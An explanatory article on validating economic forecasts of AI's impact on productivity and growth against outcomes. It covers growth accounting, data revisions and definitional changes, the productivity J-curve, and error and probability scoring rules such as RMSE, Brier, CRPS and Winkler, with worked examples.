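# Checking Economic Forecasts About Transformative Technologies Against What Happened

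## What is being forecast, and what it means to validate it

Economists, banks and AI researchers publish forecasts of how much a major new technology will change output, productivity and employment, often over ten years or more. Their forecasts for artificial intelligence (AI) differ widely. The MIT economist Daron Acemoglu calculated in *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (2024) that AI would raise US total factor productivity, a measure of how efficiently an economy uses its labor and capital, by no more than 0.66 percent over ten years, or about 0.07 percentage points a year. Hatzius, Briggs and colleagues at the investment bank Goldman Sachs estimated in *The Potentially Large Effects of Artificial Intelligence on Economic Growth* (2023) that AI could add just under 1.5 percentage points a year to US labor productivity growth for a decade. The AI researchers Erdil and Besiroglu, in *Explosive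 growth from AI automation* (2023), put the odds of explosive growth, meaning economic growth far above the historical range, at about even by the end of this century.

Outcomes should eventually settle a disagreement this large. Ex post validation means testing a forecast, or the model behind it, against outcomes observed after the forecast was made. Validating the three forecasts above first requires establishing what each one predicts, because Acemoglu's is about total factor productivity, Goldman's is about labor productivity, and Erdil and Besiroglu's is about world output.

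### Labor productivity, TFP and growth accounting

Labor productivity is output per hour worked, adjusted for inflation. It rises when workers get more or better equipment, and it also rises when they find ways to produce more with the equipment they have. Total factor productivity (TFP) is output per unit of combined labor and capital, so it leaves out the gains that come simply from adding machines. Nobody observes TFP directly. Economists obtain its growth as a remainder, through growth accounting, which splits output growth into the contributions of labor, capital and TFP:

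growth of output = TFP growth + (capital's share of income × growth of capital) + (labor's share of income × growth of hours worked)

In a hypothetical economy, owners of capital receive one third of income and workers two thirds. In one year, output grows by 3 percent, the capital stock by 4 percent and hours worked by 1 percent. Capital contributes a third of 4, or 1.33 points, and labor contributes two thirds of 1, or 0.67 points. Together they account for 2 of the 3 points of output growth, and the remaining point is growth in total factor productivity (TFP). Labor productivity grows by 2 percent, since output grows by 3 percent and hours by 1 percent. Half of that comes from TFP growth and half from the increase in capital per hour worked.

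An invention's effect on labor productivity is larger than its effect on total factor productivity (TFP). An invention that raises TFP also makes investment more profitable, and in standard models firms add capital until the capital stock has grown in line with output. With a capital share of one third, a 1 percent rise in TFP eventually raises labor productivity by 1.5 percent. *Miracle or Myth?* (Filippucci, Gal and Schief, 2024), a study from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, gave one forecast in both units, as 0.25 to 0.6 percentage points a year of TFP growth and as 0.4 to 0.9 points of labor productivity growth.

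This conversion turns Acemoglu's 0.07 points into about 0.1. *Macroeconomic productivity gains from Artificial Intelligence in G7 economies* (Filippucci, Gal and colleagues, 2025) attributes the same labor productivity figure to him. The conversion narrows the gap between Acemoglu and the Goldman economists from a factor of more than twenty to about fifteen, which is still large. US productivity grew by an average of 1.3 percent a year in the decade through 2022, according to Bloomberg's *Goldman Says AI Will Spur US Productivity Jump, Global Growth*, so the Goldman estimate would more than double the recent rate, while Acemoglu's would be hard to notice.

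Forecasts of levels are also easy to confuse with forecasts of growth rates. *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (Arnon 2025), from the Penn Wharton Budget Model, projects that US TFP and GDP will be 1.5 percent higher by 2035 than they would be without AI. That is the whole gain accumulated by 2035, whereas Goldman's 1.5 is the number of percentage points added to productivity growth every year. Ten years of that faster growth would leave productivity about 16 percent higher, roughly ten times Arnon's gain.

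### How long the effect lasts, and when it is due

Many of these forecasts treat AI as a general-purpose technology, like electricity and computing. In *The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI*, Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2026) list three defining features of such technologies: they are widely adopted, they prompt further innovations, and the core technology keeps improving. An ordinary innovation speeds up productivity growth while firms are adopting it, and the effect fades once the market is saturated, but a general-purpose technology keeps restarting that cycle.

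Whether AI behaves this way affects when a check can be informative. Arnon projects that AI's boost to TFP growth will rise from 0.01 points in 2025 to 0.18 points in 2030, peak at about 0.2 points in 2032, then fall to roughly 0.1 points by the end of the 2030s and eventually to less than 0.04. The projection leaves out any effect of AI on innovation itself. Baily and colleagues see suggestive evidence of such an effect and expect a longer-lasting boost. Both forecasts show productivity growth rising in the early 2030s, so the direction of the data in those years would not distinguish them. Data from the late 2030s might, because the boost Arnon projects should be fading by then.

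A forecast's horizon is the time between making the forecast and the date it refers to, and a "long" horizon here means ten years or more. Some forecasts have no clear horizon. Hatzius and colleagues wrote of a ten-year period "following widespread adoption" and called the timing of a boom hard to predict, so their forecast has a length but no starting date. If productivity is still flat in 2036, a defender can reply that widespread adoption came late and the ten years have barely begun.

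Later in 2023 the bank gave a dated forecast that AI would add 0.1 points to US GDP growth in 2027 and 0.4 points in 2034 (Advisor Perspectives, *Goldman Lifts US, Global Long-Term Growth Forecasts on AI Boost*, 2023). The bank had not changed its mind about the technology when its figure dropped from 1.5 to 0.4. Goldman Sachs' *AI may start to boost US GDP in 2027* explains that the bank's existing growth forecasts already include gains from new technology, so adding the full AI effect would count some of it twice. Underlying productivity growth has also been slowing, and the economists assume that most firms will take years to adopt AI. The dated forecast is the one that can be checked against what happened, though it is for GDP growth, which is yet another quantity.

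### Conditional forecasts, unconditional forecasts and model runs

An unconditional forecast is what the forecaster expects, all things considered, while a conditional forecast is what they expect if a named condition holds. Respondents to the survey in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) gave both kinds. They forecast US GDP growth of 2.5 percent a year unconditionally, and the experts among them forecast around 4 percent if AI progress is rapid. If AI progress turns out to be slow and growth is 2 percent, that result would count against the unconditional forecast but would not test the conditional one.

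Forecasters do not always distinguish conditional forecasts from unconditional ones. Erdil and Besiroglu's introduction gives about even odds that widespread automation followed by explosive growth will happen this century. Their discussion gives the same odds of explosive growth, but on the condition that artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI able to do most or all of the tasks in the economy, arrives this century. If AGI is the only plausible route to explosive growth, the unconditional probability is the conditional one multiplied by the chance of AGI. Both can then be about one half only if AGI is close to certain. With a 60 percent chance of AGI, the unconditional probability would be 30 percent. The paper argues only for the conditional forecast, so it is fairer to judge the paper by that one.

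A number that comes out of a model may not be anyone's forecast. *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham 2025) collects fourteen estimates, including 30 percent annual growth from GATE, a model built at the research organization Epoch AI. GATE's lead author, Ege Erdil, has said he does not personally predict such growth in the US over the next ten years, although the model produces it under some reasonable settings. The collection also includes a Bank for International Settlements study that assumes 1.5 points of extra annual productivity growth, a figure based partly on the Goldman report. If that figure proves right, the bank's economists deserve no separate credit for it, because they were working out the consequences of someone else's estimate.

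Scenario papers have a similar status. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), published by the AI company Anthropic's research institute, describes three paths to 2030. In the "modest" path, AI adds less than half a percentage point to GDP growth, and in the "extreme" path, growth reaches 15 percent a year. The paper links assumptions about AI capabilities to economic results, so a reader testing it would first have to check which capabilities arrived and then look at GDP.

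### Forecasts now awaiting their outcomes

The table below lists eight claims whose outcomes are still to come. One is a bet by Moll and Imas (2026) that US growth per person will stay below 15 percent in every year through 2033. They were responding to predictions by AI insiders, which they collected in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, of 10 to 15 percent growth, 30 percent growth and yearly doublings of the economy.

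| Author | Made | Quantity | Size | Due |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hatzius and colleagues | March 2023 | US labor productivity growth | Just under 1.5 points a year | No date: the ten years after widespread adoption |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | September 2023 | World output | More than 30 percent above its previous peak within a year; about even odds if AGI arrives | 2100 |
| Goldman Sachs | October 2023 | US GDP growth | 0.1 points in 2027, rising to 0.4 | 2034 |
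| Acemoglu | 2024 | US TFP | At most 0.66 percent in total | About 2034 |
| Arnon | September 2025 | US TFP and GDP | 1.5 percent above a path without AI | 2035 |
| Filippucci and colleagues | 2025 | US and UK labor productivity growth | 0.4 to 1.3 points a year | 2034 |
| Korinek and colleagues | September 2026 | GDP growth, by scenario | From under 0.5 extra points to a rate of 15 percent a year | 2030 |
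| Moll and Imas | September 2026 | US real GDP per person | Growth below 15 percent in every year | 2033 |

Several rows in the table need qualification. Acemoglu's working paper had a ceiling of 0.71 percent, as Cunningham records, and the journal version lowered it to 0.66. Both round to 0.07 points a year, so the difference barely matters here, but anyone judging the forecast should still state which version they are testing. Filippucci and colleagues' range covers three adoption scenarios, modeled on the spread of electricity (slow), computers and the internet (medium), and mobile phones (fast). The medium and fast scenarios also assume more capable AI. The researchers attach no probabilities to the scenarios, so an outcome of 0.8 points would fall within the range but wouldn't show that they had expected it.

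Only some of the forecast quantities will ever appear in official statistics. The bet can be settled from the published figure for US GDP per person in 2033, but checking Arnon's figure requires a counterfactual estimate of what GDP would have been in 2035 without AI.

Early data cannot yet show which forecast is most accurate. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) found that AI's effect on aggregate US productivity appears small so far, and that the recent pickup in productivity probably has older causes. This is consistent with Acemoglu's forecast, but also with Arnon's, which expected almost no effect in 2025, and with the Goldman forecast that gives dates, which expects no measurable effect before 2027.

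### Accuracy, soundness and reasonableness

People who ask whether a forecast was right may mean that the predicted number was close to the outcome, that the model behind it was sound, or that the forecast was reasonable given the evidence available at the time. A forecast can do well on one of these and badly on another.

A bad model can produce an accurate forecast if its errors offset each other. Filippucci and colleagues estimate productivity growth by multiplying the productivity gain on tasks where people use AI, the share of tasks exposed to AI, and the share of firms that adopt it. Suppose a forecaster uses the same method and puts these at 30, 50 and 40 percent, which predicts a 6 percent rise in productivity over the decade. If the true gain per task turns out to be 60 percent and true adoption only 20 percent, with exposure as expected, productivity still rises by 6 percent. But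 if the forecaster uses the same estimates of task gain and exposure to predict the total gain once every firm has adopted AI, the answer will be 15 percent, when the true figure is 30. Checking each input, and not only the total, would have exposed the errors.

A sound model can also produce a prediction that misses badly. Goldman forecast that the US economy would grow by 2.3 percent in 2034, with AI contributing 0.4 points of that. If a financial crisis shrinks the economy by 1 percent that year, the growth forecast will be off by 3.3 points, even if AI contributes exactly what the economists expected. The error would then come from the unstated assumption that nothing else large would happen, not from their account of AI.

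It also matters which part of a model is being tested. The MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* points out that Acemoglu and the economists Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used the same formula but reached very different results because they used different inputs. Aghion and Bunel's median estimate is 0.68 percentage points of TFP growth a year, about ten times Acemoglu's. If the outcome is near 0.7, Acemoglu's inputs will look poor, but the formula will not, since it gives about that figure with Aghion and Bunel's inputs.

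Whether a forecast was reasonable depends only on what the forecaster could have known. The Goldman economists expected a slow start because the productivity booms from the electric motor and the personal computer came more than a decade after the inventions, and showed up in national data only once about half of the affected businesses had adopted the technology. If AI spreads much faster, their figure for 2027 will prove too low, but it will still have been a fair reading of the history available in 2023. Conversely, a commentator might have predicted in 2023 that AI would add one percentage point to growth, only because one is a round number, and turn out to be correct. When enough people publish forecasts, someone will be right by chance, and that is no reason to trust that person's next forecast.

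A reasonable forecast can rest on a model that later proves unsound. Filippucci and colleagues set the gain per task at 30 percent, the average of the three most precisely estimated effects from experiments, to limit the risk of relying on cases where AI worked unusually well. That choice was defensible in 2025, and would remain so even if gains measured on single tasks later failed to carry over to whole firms. A stricter judge might object to the exposure ratings, which describe what the language models of 2023 could do, alone or with extra software, because newer models could do more by late 2025.

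Objections of that kind can be checked before the outcome is known. Arnon attributes much of the difference from Acemoglu's estimate to how Acemoglu read a published scale of how far AI can automate each task. Acemoglu read the scale more narrowly than its original definitions and counted about 20 percent of the economy as exposed, compared with Arnon's 40 percent. Anyone can compare the two readings with the scale today, years before either forecast falls due.

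## Which figure counts as the outcome

When a forecast comes due, official statistics often give more than one figure for what happened. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) first reported that US nonfarm productivity grew 0.8 percent in 1996. Later revisions raised the figure to 2.7 percent, according to *A Retrospective Look at the U.S. Productivity Growth Resurgence* (2008) by Dale Jorgenson, Mun Ho and Kevin Stiroh.

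The revision also changes which period of growth 1996 seems to belong to. In a review of its past economic forecasts, the US Congressional Budget Office (CBO 2023) puts average productivity growth at about 1.5 percent a year from 1974 to the mid-1990s, and at more than 3 percent a year for nearly a decade from 1997. Growth of 0.8 percent would make 1996 a poor year even for the slow period, while the revised 2.7 percent makes it look like the beginning of the computer boom.

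Suppose that in 1995 one economist had forecast productivity growth of 1.0 percent for the next year, and another had forecast 2.5 percent. The first economist would have missed the first published figure, 0.8 percent, by 0.2 points, and the second by 1.7. The revised figure, 2.7 percent, reverses those errors and makes the second forecast the better one. A judge who hadn't chosen a figure beforehand could therefore decide the winner by choosing which figure to use.

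### Revisions and data vintages

In economics, a statistic's vintage is the version that was available on a given date. Croushore (2026), in *Improving Biased Forecasts in Real Time*, describes the usual schedule of releases and revisions for US GDP. The Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), which compiles GDP, publishes an initial estimate about a month after each quarter ends and revises it in each of the next two months. An annual revision, usually at the end of July, typically covers the previous three calendar years. Every few years, a benchmark revision also changes the methods and can alter the entire series. Revisions to output also change measured productivity.

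Employment figures are also revised. In September 2025, BLS announced a preliminary revision that cut its count of jobs for March 2025 by 911,000, or about 0.6 percent. CBO (2025) spread the revision evenly over the twelve months to that March, which lowers job growth by about 76,000 a month. If the figure for hours worked also fell by 0.6 percent and the output figures did not change, measured TFP would be about 0.4 percent higher, using growth accounting with a labor share of two thirds. That is more than half of the 0.66 percent that Acemoglu gave as the upper limit for AI's effect on TFP over ten years.

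First-release scoring compares a forecast with the first figure the agency publishes. The result is available early and later revisions don't change it, but it relies on the least complete data. Fixed-lag scoring waits for a set time, for example until the first annual revision, so that it compares every forecast with data of similar maturity. Latest-vintage scoring uses whatever figure the agency is publishing on the day of the check. This figure draws on the most evidence, but the next revision may change the result. CBO (2013) used current vintages to review its own forecasts, and noted that revisions can make errors harder to interpret.

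The first two methods require old data, which agencies replace when they publish new figures. *A real-time data set for macroeconomists* (Croushore and Stark, 2001) provides an archive of quarterly snapshots of the major US series. The archive also makes a fair hindcast possible. In a hindcast, researchers give a forecasting method only the data up to a past date and use it to predict what followed. With the archive, they can supply the figures economists had on that date rather than later revisions.

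Van Dijk, Franses and Ravazzolo (2007) point out in *Evaluating Real-Time Forecasts in Real-Time* that a forecast's accuracy may depend crucially on which data it is compared with. Croushore sees no right choice in general, because agencies may keep revising a figure forever. If each revision brings the figure closer to a fixed true value, later data are better. But if a benchmark revision redefines the quantity, the latest figure measures something the forecaster never tried to predict, and Croushore favors the last release before the redefinition.

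Revisions to a single year matter less when a forecast covers many years. Raising one year's growth by 1.9 points, as happened with 1996, raises a ten-year average by only 0.19 points a year. That is still large compared with some forecasts. It is nearly three times Acemoglu's 0.07 points and about as large as Arnon's projected boost at its peak. But Moll and Imas bet that growth per person would stay below 15 percent, and a revision like that of 1996 could change the result only if some year's published growth came within about two points of that threshold.

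### When the definition changes

In October 1999, BEA began to count software as investment. Until then, only software that manufacturers built into their equipment had counted, as BEA's *Recognition of Business and Government Expenditures for Software as Investment* explains. GDP leaves out whatever firms use up in producing other things, to avoid counting it twice. If a bank bought a $10 million program in 1995, the old rules treated the purchase as a cost of production that added nothing to GDP, while the new rules treat it as an investment that adds $10 million. BEA also applied the new rules to past years, back to 1959.

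Reclassifying software affected GDP growth as well as the level of GDP, because software spending was growing much faster than the economy, from $1 billion in 1966 to $159 billion in 1998. BEA estimates that software accounted for 0.15 to 0.20 percentage points of average real GDP growth from 1989 to 1998. In a rougher calculation for the expansion that began in 1991, the St. Louis Fed (1999) puts the effect of the reclassification at about 0.1 percentage points a year. Before the change, CBO expected it to raise 1995 GDP by about 0.7 percent and to have a negligible effect on nominal growth. CBO called its estimates a lower bound because they left out the software that firms wrote for themselves.

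Suppose an economist forecast in 1988 that real GDP would grow by 2.8 percent a year for ten years, and under the rules of 1988 it did. Under the new definition, growth was about 2.95 to 3.0 percent, so a perfect forecast now looks too low. The difference is small, but so are some forecasts of AI's effect. Goldman Sachs expects AI to add 0.1 points to US GDP growth in 2027, less than this accounting change added to average growth in the 1990s.

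A judge can avoid penalizing the forecaster for a change in definition by scoring the forecast on the old one, most simply by using the last release before the change. Croushore gives the example of a 1994 forecast of GDP growth. At the time, BEA valued output at the prices of a single base year. Early in 1996 it switched to chain-weighting, which keeps updating the prices, and the whole history of GDP growth changed. The forecast was about the old measure, so Croushore would compare it with the last figures BEA published using that measure.

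This works well over a year or two but often fails over ten. Croushore's data include eleven benchmark revisions up to 2023, roughly one every five years since the mid-1970s, though not all changed a definition as much as those of 1996 and 1999. A ten-year forecast will usually span two. By the end of that period, BEA may have stopped publishing the series that was forecast.

Even a two-year forecast can't always be checked against the series it was made for, because that series may be discontinued. In the early 1980s CBO forecast gross national product, a measure similar to GDP, in 1972 prices. BEA dropped that series in late 1985, so the forecasts from early 1984 and early 1985 have no matching outcome. The same thing happened to the forecasts from 1990, 1991, 1994 and 1995. CBO (2002) therefore scored all its growth forecasts against a substitute, a chain-type index that BEA published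 for the whole period. This is reasonable, but some of the measured error comes from the mismatch between the two series.

Another method is to remove the newly counted item. BEA published real GDP with and without software, so a judge can subtract software's contribution from the growth rate. The gap between BEA's estimate and the St. Louis Fed's suggests that this correction could be off by 0.05 to 0.1 percentage points a year. Forecasters can also choose a quantity that revisions affect less. When CBO assessed its forecasts of taxable income, it scored the change in taxable income as a share of total income, because revisions to the level were large enough to distort the comparison.

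### What the statistics miss

Even a final figure may be a poor measure of what people gained. Sytsma (2025), in *The Dynamics Behind Artificial Intelligence's Impact on Productivity Growth*, a paper from the research organization RAND, describes several gaps. One is that statistics that miss improvements in quality overstate inflation and understate growth. If spending on phones rises by 5 percent and statisticians record a 5 percent price increase, they will report no growth in real output. But if 3 points of that increase paid for better phones, true inflation was only 2 percent and real output grew by about 3 percent.

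GDP also largely leaves out what search engines, social media and many chatbots are worth to their users, because these services are free. The output of services is hard to count in general, since a hospital or a law firm has no unit of output as obvious as a car factory's cars.

These gaps are real, but anyone who uses them to excuse a failed forecast of faster growth has to show that mismeasurement got worse. US labor productivity growth fell from 2.8 percent a year in 1995–2004 to 1.3 percent in 2005–2016, and Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Modern Productivity Paradox*, cite four studies, each with its own data and method, that found mismeasurement was not the main cause. The statistics surely missed many benefits in earlier eras too. If they understated growth by half a point in both periods, for example, true growth would have fallen from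 3.3 to 1.8 percent, and the slowdown would be just as large.

### The productivity J-curve

For general-purpose technologies, there is an argument that it does get worse for a while. The argument concerns intangible investment, which is spending on useful things with no physical form, such as training or a new way of organizing work. Sytsma compares a company that spends $100 million on a factory with one that spends the same amount on developing an AI model, redesigning its business around it and retraining its staff. The national accounts treat the factory as an investment but much of the second company's spending as an operating cost. Since BEA has counted in-house programming as investment since 1999, the uncounted investment is probably mostly the redesign and the retraining.

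*The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2021) models how this affects measured productivity. In a made-up example, an economy with a fixed workforce and equipment initially produces 100 units of output a year. In year 1, firms adopt a new technology and move 5 percent of their effort from production to redesigning how they work. In year 2, everyone returns to production, and the redesign lets them make one extra unit.

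| Year | Output counted | Know-how built, not counted | Measured TFP growth | Corrected TFP growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0 | – | – |
| 1 | 95 | 5 | −5 percent | 0 |
| 2 | 101 | 0 | +6.3 percent | 0 |

In year 1, statisticians see the same workers and machines producing less, so measured TFP falls. But the economy still produced 100 units' worth, including 5 units of know-how. In year 2, output jumps from 95 to 101 with no visible increase in inputs, so statisticians count the whole jump as TFP growth. But the know-how from year 1 was an unrecorded input, and the extra unit is the return on it. Full accounts would show no TFP growth in either year. Measured productivity therefore starts out too low and later grows too fast, and a plot of the error over time looks roughly like the letter J.

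In practice, firms adopt the technology at different times, so the early phase can last for many years. Brynjolfsson and colleagues applied their method to intangible investment related to computer hardware and software, and their corrected level of US TFP at the end of 2017 was 15.9 percent higher than the official one. Even if that gap had opened over fifty years, it would have averaged about 0.3 percentage points a year, several times the annual TFP effect that Acemoglu expects from AI. But the correction is a model's estimate, because nobody records what a reorganized workflow is worth, and a different way of valuing it would give a different gap.

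The theory also implies that official figures overstate productivity growth once firms begin to benefit from their earlier investments, so a forecaster who adds hidden gains to the early years must also subtract some of the measured gains later.

### Measured GDP or welfare

Critics can fairly object that a forecaster can explain away any result by blaming mismeasurement. If productivity stays flat, the forecaster can say, perhaps correctly, that the gains arrived and the statistics missed them.

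It is best to score forecasters on the quantity they named. If they forecast GDP without saying otherwise, the outcome is GDP as the statistical agency measures it. The gaps in the accounts are well known, so forecasters can allow for them in advance. Someone who believes in the J-curve can forecast weak measured productivity growth through a stated year and strong growth after it. (Without a stated year, the claim that growth is delayed is hard to test, which is a separate problem.) If the forecast still fails, mismeasurement may help explain the miss and may be a good reason to write the next forecast differently, but it doesn't change the score.

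Some forecasts are about welfare, meaning how well off people are, and GDP is a poor test of these. If a household stops paying an accountant $300 for tax advice and gets equally good advice from a free chatbot, the advice drops out of GDP, even though the household still gets it and keeps the $300. Conversely, building a data center adds to GDP straight away, whether or not anyone ever benefits from the computing.

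A welfare forecast therefore needs its own measure. Candidates include hours of leisure, life expectancy, and the amount of money people would want in return for giving up a service for a month. These could easily move differently, since a technology might give people more free time without making them live longer. Forecasters should name the measure, and the survey or data series behind it, when they make the forecast. Otherwise, they can wait for the results and pick whichever measure went up.

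## How forecast errors are scored, and how much one outcome can show

Once a judge has chosen the outcome figure, finding the error of a single forecast takes one subtraction. CBO subtracts the actual value from the forecast, so a positive error means that the forecast was too high. With several forecasts, the judge also has to combine the errors. Suppose a forecaster predicts productivity growth one year ahead, five years in a row:

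| Year | Forecast (percent) | Outcome (percent) | Error (points) | Error of a constant forecast of 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 0.0 | +2.0 | +1.5 |
| 4 | 2.5 | 2.0 | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| 5 | 3.0 | 2.5 | +0.5 | −1.0 |

The mean error is the average of the five errors, 0.5 points. It measures bias, and here the forecasts were too high on average. High and low errors cancel, so a forecaster who is 3 points too high one year and 3 points too low the next has a mean error of zero.

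The mean absolute error ignores the signs. In the example it is 3.5 divided by 5, or 0.7 points.

The root mean square error (RMSE) is the square root of the average squared error. The squared errors are 0.25, 0, 4, 0.25 and 0.25, their average is 0.95, and the root is 0.97 points. Year 3 accounts for 57 percent of the total absolute error but 84 percent of the total squared error, so rare large misses affect the RMSE more than they affect the average absolute error. CBO uses the RMSE as its main measure of accuracy. It also reports the two-thirds spread, which is the range of errors left after discarding the highest and lowest sixths, so that one unusual year can't dominate the result.

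The choice between absolute and squared error matters a lot when a forecaster sees a small chance of a very large change. Suppose an economist thinks there is an 80 percent chance that growth in some future year will be 2 percent, and a 20 percent chance that AI will raise it to 12 percent. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (2015) explains that absolute error suits forecasts of the median and squared error suits forecasts of the mean. The economist should therefore forecast the median, 2 percent, if scored by absolute error, and the mean, 4 percent, if scored by squared error. Two economists with identical beliefs could appear to disagree because they expected to be scored differently.

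### Skill, bias and chance

An RMSE of 0.97 points is hard to judge on its own, because some quantities are easier to forecast than others. We can compare it with the error of a benchmark forecast, a simple rule that anyone could have followed, such as "no change". The last column of the table uses the rule that growth will equal its past average, which I take to be 1.5 percent. That rule has a mean square error of 0.70, compared with the forecaster's 0.95. Skill is the proportion of the benchmark's mean square error that the forecaster removes, here 1 − 0.95/0.70, or −36 percent, which means the forecaster did worse than someone who predicted 1.5 percent every year.

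Forecasters can also be compared with one another. In its 2025 review, CBO compared its record with those of the Administration and two surveys of forecasters. Such a comparison shows who did best, but if they all missed the same recession, a simple rule might have beaten all of them.

Mincer and Zarnowitz (1969), in *The Evaluation of Economic Forecasts*, developed a test for systematic errors. It fits a straight line to past forecasts and outcomes:

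outcome = a + b × forecast + remaining error

If a forecaster makes no systematic errors, a is 0 and b is 1, apart from chance. In the example, both are 0.5, so when the forecast was a point higher, growth was only half a point higher on average. Replacing each forecast with 0.5 plus half of its value would have cut the mean square error from 0.95 to 0.575, below the benchmark's 0.70. The forecasts therefore contained useful information, even though they were less accurate than the simple benchmark rule.

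Mincer and Zarnowitz found the same pattern in real forecasts. One set of forecasts of US consumer spending for 1953–63 had a mean square error 2.9 times that of a projection from past spending. After they corrected both for systematic error, the ratio was less than 0.4. Such a correction uses the outcomes, so it will improve later forecasts only if the forecaster keeps making the same mistakes. It also requires fitting a line to a series of forecasts and outcomes. Mincer and Zarnowitz had eleven annual outcomes for this set, but a single ten-year forecast gives only one point, which isn't enough to determine a line.

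The Diebold-Mariano test checks whether one forecaster's lead over another could be luck. For each year, the judge subtracts one forecaster's squared error from the other's, then divides the average difference by its standard error, which is the typical size of the chance variation in that average. In the example, the forecaster's squared error minus the benchmark's is 0.25, 0, 1.75, 0 and −0.75. The average is 0.25 and its standard error is about 0.41, so the benchmark's lead is only 0.6 standard errors, below the common threshold of two for ruling out luck as a likely explanation.

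Even several decades of forecasts may not show which of two forecasters is more accurate. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) tested whether its root mean square error differed from the Administration's by more than chance would explain, using records that mostly go back to around 1980. CBO's error was significantly smaller in only 4 of 20 comparisons, and the Administration's was never significantly smaller.

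### Scores for probabilities

Some forecasts are probabilities, such as Erdil and Besiroglu's even odds of explosive growth. The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower is better. A forecaster who gives an event a 30 percent chance scores 0.49 if it happens and 0.09 if it doesn't. The logarithmic score is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. The same forecast scores 1.20 if the event happens and 0.36 if it doesn't.

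Both are proper scoring rules. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) defines a rule as proper if forecasters get the best expected score by stating the probabilities they believe. Many natural-looking rules are not proper. One example is the unsquared distance between the probability and the outcome, where a lower score is better. Under this rule, a forecaster who believes the chance is 30 percent expects a score of 0.42 from saying 30 percent and 0.30 from saying zero.

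*Forecasting* (2020) points out that skill can fail in the same way. Suppose a benchmark gives explosive growth a 10 percent chance, and a judge divides the forecaster's Brier score by the benchmark's for that one event. The benchmark scores 0.81 if growth explodes and 0.01 if it doesn't, so the same error counts 81 times as much if growth doesn't explode. A forecaster who believes the chance is 20 percent would do best, on average, by saying 0.3 percent. Subtracting the benchmark's score instead avoids the problem, because the forecaster can't influence the amount subtracted.

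Proper scoring rules can still rank the same forecasters differently. Suppose a confident forecaster gives each of ten events a 1 percent chance, a cautious one gives each a 30 percent chance, and one of the events happens. The confident forecaster has the better average Brier score, 0.098 against 0.130, where lower is better, but the cautious one has the better average logarithmic score, 0.44 against 0.47. The logarithmic score rises steeply when something happens that a forecaster had almost ruled out, and it is infinite if the forecaster had given it no chance. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, note that such differences in ranking can persist even with unlimited data when both forecasters are imperfect. The judge therefore needs to choose a rule that suits the purpose, preferably before the outcomes are known.

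For a quantity such as average growth, a forecaster can give a probability to every possible value. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) evaluates the whole distribution. For every possible threshold, it takes the Brier score for the event that the outcome falls at or below that threshold, and it adds these up over all thresholds. Waghmare and Ziegel also give an equivalent formula that is easier to calculate by hand:

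CRPS = average distance between the outcome and a random draw from the forecast − half the average distance between two random draws from the forecast

Suppose three economists forecast average productivity growth over ten years. Each has a central estimate of 2.5 percent and treats every value within a range as equally likely.

| Range (percent) | CRPS if growth is 1.5 | CRPS if growth is 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
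| 2.4 to 2.6 | 0.97 | 0.02 |
| 1.0 to 4.0 | 0.58 | 0.25 |
| −5.0 to 10.0 | 1.32 | 1.25 |

If growth turns out to be 1.5 percent, all three central estimates are wrong by one point, but the range from 1.0 to 4.0 scores best. Its continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) is 0.58, which is the average distance from the outcome (1.08 points) minus half the average distance between two draws from the range (0.5). The narrow range does much better if growth is 2.5 percent. An extremely wide range scores badly in both cases, so a forecaster can't get a good score just by widening the range. For a forecast that gives only one number, the CRPS equals the absolute error, so a judge can compare it with a full distribution.

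Economists often publish a range and the probability that the outcome will fall inside it, without saying how likely each value in the range is. The Winkler score suits these forecasts. It is the width of the range, plus a penalty if the outcome falls outside. For a 68 percent range, the penalty is 6.25 times the distance between the outcome and the nearest end of the range. A growth forecast of 1 to 3 percent therefore scores 2 if growth is 2.5 percent, and 4.5 if growth is 3.4 percent.

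### Calibration and the shortage of decades

Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events occur. If a forecaster gives each of fifty events a 20 percent chance, about ten should happen. Measures such as the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) depend on both calibration and how narrow the forecasts are.

Calibration describes a set of forecasts, so one outcome provides little evidence about it. A well-calibrated forecaster's 90 percent ranges contain the outcome 90 percent of the time. Suppose an overconfident forecaster's contain it only 60 percent of the time. A single outcome inside the range is then 1.5 times as likely for the well-calibrated forecaster, which is weak evidence of good calibration. Ten independent successes would be about 58 times as likely, but if each forecast covers a separate decade, collecting them takes a century. A single miss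 is stronger evidence of overconfidence, since it is four times as likely for the overconfident forecaster, but well-calibrated 90 percent ranges also miss the outcome one time in ten.

Researchers can get more ten-year outcomes by starting a new window every year, but most of the extra data is repetition. The windows 2001–2010 and 2002–2011 share nine years. Even if growth is independent from year to year, their averages have a correlation of 0.9. The recession year 2009 falls in ten windows, so a forecaster who failed to foresee it could appear to have made ten mistakes.

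Lunsford and West (2024), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Some Long-Horizon Macroeconomic Forecasts*, show how few separate outcomes even a long history contains. They fitted six statistical models to data up to a past year and used each to forecast a 68 percent range for average growth over the next 10, 25 or 50 years. They then moved forward a year and repeated the exercise. For GDP per person, this produced 93 ten-year forecasts for each country, but at most ten that did not overlap. The same history had room for only four non-overlapping forecasts at 25 years and two at 50 years. Treating the 93 ten-year forecasts as independent would make the standard error about a third of its proper size.

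Adding countries to a test of forecasts provides less evidence than it seems to, because wars and financial crises hit many countries at once. Lunsford and West used as many as 18 countries and ten economic variables, but still avoided testing 90 percent ranges because outcomes in the tails are too rare. At a 50-year horizon, none of their six models was well calibrated.

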